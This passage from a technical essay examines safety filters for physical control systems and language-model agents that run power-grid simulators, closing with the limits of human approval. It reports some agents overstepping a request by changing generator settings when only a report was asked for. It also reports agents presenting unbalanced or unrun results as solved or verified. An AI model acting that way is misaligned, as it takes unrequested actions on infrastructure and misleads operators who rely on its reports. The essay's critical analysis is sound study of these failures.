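Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the assumptions behind the guarantee can make the filter fail. Suppose the filter without a margin approves a start at 4 m, with a predicted peak of exactly 10 m.

| What the filter got wrong | Real peak |
|---|---|
| The pump adds 2.2 m per step | 10.6 m |
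| A valve opens after the first step, and the pump then adds 3 m per step | 12 m |
| A second agent starts an identical pump at the same moment | 16 m |
| The order to stop goes out one step late | 12 m |

A margin can make up for the weak estimate of the pump only if it is large enough. Roullier and colleagues set theirs to the largest error in their recorded data. If that maximum comes from 1,000 independent runs, there is an even chance that at least one of the next 1,000 runs under the same conditions will exceed it. New conditions, such as ice, could make a larger error much more likely. On one test problem, Tonini and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only about 34% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have to be about 4.5 times as wide to reach 95%.

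Opening the valve changes the system's equations, so a margin for small errors doesn't cover that change. A relay that disconnects a power line also changes a grid's equations. The filter could instead require a plan that stays safe no matter when such a change happens, but the number of cases to check grows quickly. A 20-step plan on the western North American grid model has about 367,000 cases if any one of the 18,347 lines could be lost at any step.

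The model leaves out the coupling with the second pump, as a grid model might leave out the link between damping and voltage. Each agent's filter is correct about its own pump. If each filter also allowed for the other pump starting, neither pump could ever start, because even an empty tank would reach 12 m. The agents would have to coordinate. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists open questions for grids, including how filters on different devices interact and whether a filter can always find a feasible correction when its device has limited energy.

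Late commands can also void the guarantee. The loader's filter was meant to send a command every 0.25 seconds, but it averaged 0.28 and once took 0.59, while the loader was moving slowly. At 2 metres per second, the loader would have travelled 0.68 m in the extra 0.34 seconds, more than its clearance from the wall. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh measurements and a fallback for failed calculations among a filter's requirements. A separate timer could apply the next action of the stored plan whenever the filter misses its deadline, though a slow computer would then cause unnecessary stops.

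### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to handle an uncertain model is to widen the safety margins, but this soon rules out useful actions. If the error in the tank example could reach 1 m per step, the pump could start only when the level was 1 m or below. If it could reach 1.4 m per step, the pump could not start even when the tank was empty.

Learning the error bound during operation can recover some of this room. In the method of Tonini and colleagues, the set of states that the controller treats as safe grows as the model becomes more certain. They also recommend widening the intervals to cover 95% of held-out data. However, the filter is most restrictive, or least reliable, at the beginning. In Ledesma's design, if the margin on each side would exceed half the permitted range, the filter sets it to zero so that it can still find an action. This removes the margin when the model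 is least certain.

Neural networks make this harder because a filter, like an optimiser, can exploit a model's mistakes. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, attribute the frequent failures of earlier neural-network filters to this. Their filter admits only plans that stay in regions where the models in an ensemble largely agree. It was much safer than the earlier filters on standard simulated benchmarks. But its guarantee assumes that the models have no shared bias in those regions, and the cooling networks that did not respond to their own settings show how that assumption can fail.

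Engineers can also work out in advance which states allow recovery. A control barrier function is a formula that is positive where recovery is possible, and a filter based on one only has to keep it from falling below zero. For starting the pump, the formula is 4 m minus the level. The filter can check this quickly, but Roullier and colleagues point out that engineers need a new function whenever the limits change. Reachability calculations become impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion.

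A filter that makes the smallest correction now may also have to make larger ones later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes this problem and trains a model to estimate how much correction will be needed later.

In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) calculate how far a fast local filter's delay, changes in demand and measurement errors could push the frequency past its limit. An operator can use that figure to set a tighter limit, which is more practical than a guarantee of no violations that holds only for an ideal filter.

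### When doing nothing is also dangerous

A loader can stop, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also uses standing still as the known safe state for a simulated car. A water tank that supplies a town has no equivalent safe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) includes a tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, with an inflow switch that locks for three steps after each change. If the agent leaves the switch alone for long enough, the tank overflows or runs dry.

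Suppose the town's demand lowers the level by 1 m per step while the pump is off, and the level must stay above 2 m. The pump still raises the level by a net 2 m per step. "Pump off" is no longer a safe controller, but a simple routine that starts the pump whenever the level is at 4 m or below, and orders it to stop after one step, is safe. The level then rises to 10 m at most and falls again. The terminal safe set depends on this routine, and near 2 m the filter must start the pump even if the agent chooses to keep it off.

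The fallback routine also needs electricity. If the power fails at 10 m, the tank reaches its lower limit after eight steps, and no controller can prevent this. The state is safe only if somebody restores the power before then. A filter for such a plant should calculate how long its fallback lasts, and a grid agent should check that figure before it cuts off the pumping station.

Returning control to ordinary rules, as Google's data centres do, is a safe fallback only if those rules can bring the system back to safe operation from the state the agent leaves it in. They may not be able to if the agent has just stopped a chiller that cannot restart for two hours.

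For a grid, a natural terminal safe set is the set of states that meet the N-1 criterion with steady generation. Requiring this only at the end of the plan would let the agent put off restoring security indefinitely, because the filter would check that a way back exists without requiring the agent to take it. In the three-line example, the generators need four steps to make the grid secure again after one line opens. A filter with a five-step plan would accept the opening and then let the agent wait for one step, because four would still be enough. The next plan would also have five steps, so the filter could accept the same delay again, and so on. Designers can prevent this by requiring N-1 throughout the plan or by setting a fixed deadline for meeting it.

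When no plan respects every limit, Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 method allows violations at a penalty and looks for a way back to a state where the original filter works again. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies similar reasoning to generative AI agents and proposes safeguards that steer an agent out of danger as well as block its actions.

People still have to rank the possible harms. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) describes a safety layer for a small direct-current grid that corrects unsafe commands but heavily penalizes disconnecting customers unnecessarily. In a larger grid, weights like these could determine whether the filter overloads a line for ten minutes or cuts off a district, so the utility has to agree on them before the agent takes control.

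## Language-model agents that call engineering simulators

A predictive safety filter can enforce only limits written as formulas, but engineers usually describe what they want in sentences. A language-model agent takes a request in ordinary words, chooses a simulator, runs it and explains the output. On test grids, using a simulator removes nearly all the arithmetic errors that language models make on their own. The agents still run the wrong study, skip a check or explain a correct result wrongly.

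### From a request to a simulation

Suppose an engineer asks such an agent whether one of the three 100 MW lines in the first example can come out of service while 180 MW is flowing. The agent works in a loop:

1. The language model receives the request, along with a list of tools and a description of what each one calculates.
2. It writes a tool call, such as a power flow with line 1 open, in a fixed format that ordinary software can carry out.
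3. The simulator calculates 90 MW on each remaining line and returns the figures as text.
4. The model uses the result to decide whether to answer, run another study or change the plan.

If the model answers at this point, it will approve the outage and cite two correct numbers, even though the next fault could black out the city. A contingency analysis would reveal that risk, and the model could then test smaller transfers until the plan meets the N-1 criterion. The equations are equally accurate in both cases, so the safety of the answer depends on which study the model chooses.

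### GridDebugAgent and one line outage

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. They built several agents on this rule. One, GridDebugAgent, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to diagnose and repair faults on a simulated grid.

In one published example, a user asks the agent to disconnect the line between buses 2 and 3 and report any voltage violations or overloads. The agent saves a copy of the network, opens the line and runs an AC power flow. It finds two buses above the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal voltage, bus 5 at 1.070 and bus 7 at 1.090. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators to 1.05, runs the power flow again, finds no voltage violations and declares the network repaired.

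The voltages came from the simulator, but the agent handled the request poorly. The user had asked about overloads, and the trace contains no check of line loading. The user had asked only for a report on the outage, so changing the generators would have been an unrequested action on a live grid.

The agent was probably also wrong to tell the user that the outage had caused the high voltages. In another example, Rojas and colleagues ran a 14-bus test grid without that outage and found identical voltages at buses 5 and 7. If both examples use the same grid, as the matching figures suggest, the voltages were high before the line opened. An operator who believed the agent might reconnect the line and expect the voltages to fall.

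Rojas and colleagues then tested the agent on 39 scenarios, 13 on each of three grids. These included line outages, overloads, bad voltages and cases where the power flow calculation found no solution. For comparison, they had the same language model choose one repair without running any simulation.

| Grid | Repaired with the loop | Repaired without it | Violations with the loop | Violations without it |
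|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 48 → 8 | 48 → 36 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128 → 67 | 128 → 122 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 321 → 162 | 321 → 317 |

The loop repaired 17 scenarios, compared with 3 without it. This is good evidence that feedback from a simulator helps, but the agent had up to 50 rounds while the comparison model had one action, so the experiment can't separate the value of seeing results from the value of having more attempts. It also doesn't show how much the language model contributes, because it didn't include a simple program that tries every available action in the simulator and keeps the best.

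A scenario counted as repaired when the power flow converged with no remaining violations. The agent could cut customers' demand to achieve this without losing score, and the repaired grid did not have to meet the N-1 criterion. Performance fell on the larger grids, where the agent often ran out of rounds. The largest grid had only 57 buses.

### Where three other agents put their checks

GridMind, Grid-Agent and PowerDAG use much the same loop but check different things.

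| System | What it calculates | Main check | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Cheapest generator outputs within limits, and the loss of single elements | Format of each tool call, then the solver's output | 100% on a 118-bus grid, with every model tested |
| Grid-Agent | Power flow after switching, using batteries or cutting demand | Each plan's effect on a copy of the grid | 100% with four models, 63% and 44% with two smaller ones |
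| PowerDAG | Ten kinds of study on local distribution grids | Whether the necessary earlier steps have run | 98.0% with GPT-5.5 |

The systems can't be ranked by their success rates, because the rates measure different things. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) reports a 100% success rate on a standard optimisation case that an existing solver can handle, so the score mostly shows that the language models called the right tool.

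In one of GridMind's own examples, the agent presented a 118-bus grid case as solved with 4,242 MW of demand and only 3,868 MW of generation. Generation has to cover demand and losses, so these figures cannot describe the same isolated grid. GridMind's design calls for rejecting any mismatch above 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MW on the usual 100 MVA base, yet its validator gave the solution 7.2 out of 10. The agent's answer included the 373.6 MW imbalance and possible causes further down, but software should have rejected the result without relying on anyone to notice the problem.

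*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) tests its plans more directly, by running them on a copy of the network. One agent proposes a plan, another carries it out on the copy, and a third checks whether it fixed the violations without causing new ones. If the plan failed to help or made things worse, the system restores the copy and tries again. The hardest test began with 29 violations on a 69-bus grid.

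This would have caught the coupling at Landesbergen, provided that the copy had the right line status and protection settings. The undo function works only in the copy, because reversing a switch on a real grid does not restore the lines that tripped in the meantime. Grid-Agent can also add a battery at a bus that doesn't have one, which is unrealistic for a control room. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as exploratory and leave a comparison with conventional optimisers to future work.

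*PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026) addresses a less visible failure. Many engineering tools act on whatever network is in memory, so if an agent calls the solver without first updating the network, the solver can report success on the wrong one. One of MISO's tools failed similarly in 2003, when it treated a tripped line as available and gave a normal-looking answer.

PowerDAG keeps a list of the steps each tool depends on. If an agent tries to check voltages before solving a power flow, ordinary code blocks the call and returns the name of the missing step. The system also gives the language model worked examples of similar studies. Badmus and Pandey tested both features on 150 requests about four real distribution feeders in Vermont, with 108 tools available.

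| Agent | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 77.3% | 20.7% |
| With worked examples | 92.7% | 55.3% |
| With prerequisite checks | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| With both | 98.0% | 73.3% |

GPT-5.5 solved only three more of the 150 requests with both the examples and the checks than with the checks alone. These were single runs, so the gain could be chance. The weaker model gained much more from having both. The checks intervened in 78.8% of PowerDAG's runs across all ten models tested, which suggests that calling tools in the wrong order is common.

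The published rule requires only that an earlier tool has run at some point in the session, not that its result is still current. By itself, the rule would allow an agent to solve a power flow, change the demand and then check the old voltages. PowerDAG's score compares the agent's steps with those of an expert, but does not measure what would happen to the feeder if somebody acted on the answer.

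### Errors that tools remove and errors they leave

Giving a language model a solver almost eliminates its arithmetic errors. Rojas and colleagues gave three recent models the data for standard test grids, and randomly altered the demand and generator settings so that the models could not rely on remembered solutions. The models first had to calculate the flows themselves, and then could call a solver. The table shows GPT-5.5's average error per line over 40 cases on each grid.

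| Grid | Without a solver | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 3.1 MW | 0.003 MW |
| 30 buses | 6.4 MW | 0.002 MW |
| 57 buses | 40.6 MW | 0.002 MW |
| 118 buses | 98.8 MW | 0.003 MW |

The other two models were off by 54 and 68 MW per line on the largest grid. Errors that large make the forecast useless for deciding whether a 100 MW line will trip. GPT-5.5's predicted flows on that grid also left an average imbalance of 83 MW per bus.

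A solver helps only if the language model calls it. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a separate system, despite the similar name, that assesses requests to connect new generators or large loads. During development, one language model gave a user a load limit of about 127 MW for a bus without running the capacity search. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. Grid-Mind now uses ordinary code to recognise common capacity questions and start the search without relying on the model. In a later test on a few such questions, the models called the tool even with this protection off, so the test doesn't show how much the protection helps.

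An agent can also run an accurate study of a connection the user did not intend. An earlier version of Grid-Mind often guessed when a user left out the location, size or type of a connection, and it handled only 2 of 15 such requests correctly. After Shamseldein added a rule that makes the system ask for missing details, it handled all 15 correctly, but it also asked unnecessary questions about some complete requests. Overall, the system chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, in 84% of 50 tests.

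Missing contingencies are harder to notice, because a shorter list of problems makes the grid seem safer. Jin and colleagues asked six language models to find the five most critical lines on the 118-bus grid. Five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, replaced one line with another and reported 165%. If all six started from the same grid, a power-flow solver should give only one answer for the worst overload, so either GPT-5 Mini made an error or the other five missed the most dangerous outage. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' design and training, but running every outage in ordinary code and sorting the results would show which answer is correct.

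An agent can also miss hazards when its studies are correct, because of its rules for choosing tests and judging results. By default, Grid-Mind rejects a connection on N-1 grounds only if it causes a new failure. If losing one line would already load another to 115% of its limit, a new connection that raised this to 130% could pass unless the user switched on a stricter option. Unlike most of these agents, Grid-Mind can also simulate how a grid swings after a fault, but it runs this test only for equipment that connects through inverters, such as solar plants and batteries. It treats a data centre as ordinary load, so it would run only the steady-state checks, which would not reveal a mass disconnection like the one in Virginia.

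Most of these errors can be fixed without a better language model. Software can run the full list of outages every time, reject any result that fails to balance, and record which version of the network each number applies to. The language model would then have fewer chances to choose the wrong study. It would also lose some of the flexibility that made it useful, and designers would still have to think of the right checks.

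### Acting without a simulator

In the power-flow test, none of the three language models could reliably calculate a grid's flows alone. Results on other tasks were more mixed. Rojas and colleagues also asked models to forecast a wind turbine's output for 48 hours. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average error score of 1,072 kW with a plain prompt and 241 kW when also given a weather forecast and some facts about turbines. A conventional neural network's average error score was 316 kW. This suggests that a language model can make a useful forecast with the right information, but the test covered only the effect of weather on a turbine and did not include any actions by an agent.

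*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, September 2026) describes a longer test, in which agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna managed a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. One agent summarised the state of the crop, another chose whether to irrigate or fertilise, a third could change the amount, and a fourth reviewed the result to inform the next decision. Ordinary code checked that each action was valid, but no agent simulated an action before taking it.

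| Yield, kg per hectare | Familiar conditions | New weather, place and soil |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 4,152 | 6,519 |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | 5,976 | 110 |

In familiar conditions, the agents produced 69% of the trained controller's yield, using 68 kg of nitrogen per hectare while the controller used 554 kg. When conditions changed, the controller's performance collapsed and the agents did far better than it did. But the controller had trained only in the familiar conditions, so this gap may be due more to its narrow training than to the agents' ability to foresee consequences. The study reports one yield for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs.

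The agents also had time to learn from their actions on the crop. In one case, the reviewing agent saw available potassium rise after an application, and the next decision was to apply a little nitrogen instead of more potassium. The agents could not remove the potassium they had added, but a small excess did not destroy the crop before the next measurement. By contrast, an agent that opens the wrong power line might not get another decision before the grid collapses.

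A reactor study from December 2025 comes closest to reliable action without a simulator. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues trained a language model to move a reactor's control rods. The model has 360 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Given the present power and a target, it outputs a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of rods.

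The training data came from a reactor simulator and included only commands that had worked. The model first learned what valid rod commands look like, then which commands produce a given change in power. A version that skipped the first stage succeeded in 0.3% of tests. The researchers ran each full model's commands in the simulator 2,000 times, without correcting them first.

| Training scenarios | Final power within 5% of target | Within 1% |
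|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

The largest model never missed by more than 10% in 2,000 runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about one such miss in 670 runs. The model did worst on the smallest adjustments, with 86% of changes under 10% ending close enough to the target. If the reactor was steady at the start, leaving the rods alone would have passed for changes of up to about 5%.

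This model doesn't need a simulator when it acts, but the same simulator was used to train and test it. It resembles a surrogate run in reverse, producing the command for a desired result. Every run began with the rods in the same position, and each task was a single move. The score depended only on the final power, so a dangerous peak before that point would not have counted as a failure. Lee and colleagues say the model does not yet handle faulty sensors or abnormal operation, and present it as one possible component of a system with other protections.

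### Advice, simulated action and live control

GridMind, Grid-Mind and PowerDAG give advice by running studies and leave the decision to a person. GridDebugAgent and Grid-Agent change the grid, but only in simulation, and the wheat and reactor systems also act only in simulation. No language model operated live equipment in any of this research, so the reported success rates are little evidence of how well these agents would handle late commands, stuck breakers or neighbours who act at the same moment.

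TenneT and NESO also keep a person in charge of switching, even with tools that do not use language models. Swissgrid's fully automated tool handles only reserve power.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries also recommended human oversight in their principles for AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The agencies advise operators to understand how AI can fail, consider whether a particular use justifies the risk, test and govern the system, and keep a safe fallback. The principles are advisory and set no minimum standard for an agent's forecasts.

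GridMind stores tool results with timestamps, so an auditor could trace a reported voltage to the calculation that produced it. The auditor would also need to know which studies the agent didn't run.

### What human approval can catch

The case for human approval is that operators often know things that are not in the model. In Spain, somebody in the control room might have known that a line was out of service to hold the voltage down, even if the data showed only that it was open. In the commercial cooling trial, facility managers recognised bad situations that they had never written down as limits. A person may also notice when an agent answers a different question from the one they asked, a mistake GridDebugAgent made.

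But approval is a weak check if the operator sees only the agent's conclusion. Rojas and colleagues point out that a language model's output sounds equally confident whether its numbers are correct or not, so an operator can't judge them without running the tool again. An operator can also make the same mistake as the agent. At Landesbergen, the dispatchers believed that coupling the busbars would relieve the line, so they would probably have approved an agent's proposal to do it.

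Lack of time also limits how well human approval works. An agent that proposes an action every five minutes makes 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If each takes five minutes to check properly, one operator has no time for other work and will probably start approving them out of habit. During a voltage cascade, relays can act within a fraction of a second, so a person can only approve the response in advance.

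Approval is therefore most useful for actions that can wait and that the agent rarely proposes. Its usefulness also depends on what the operator sees. For the three-line repair, the message "all flows within limits" encourages the operator to approve. A better display would add the flow after one more failure, the line's rating and the age of the data. It should also list the effects the simulator leaves out, because the operator's own knowledge is most likely to help with those.
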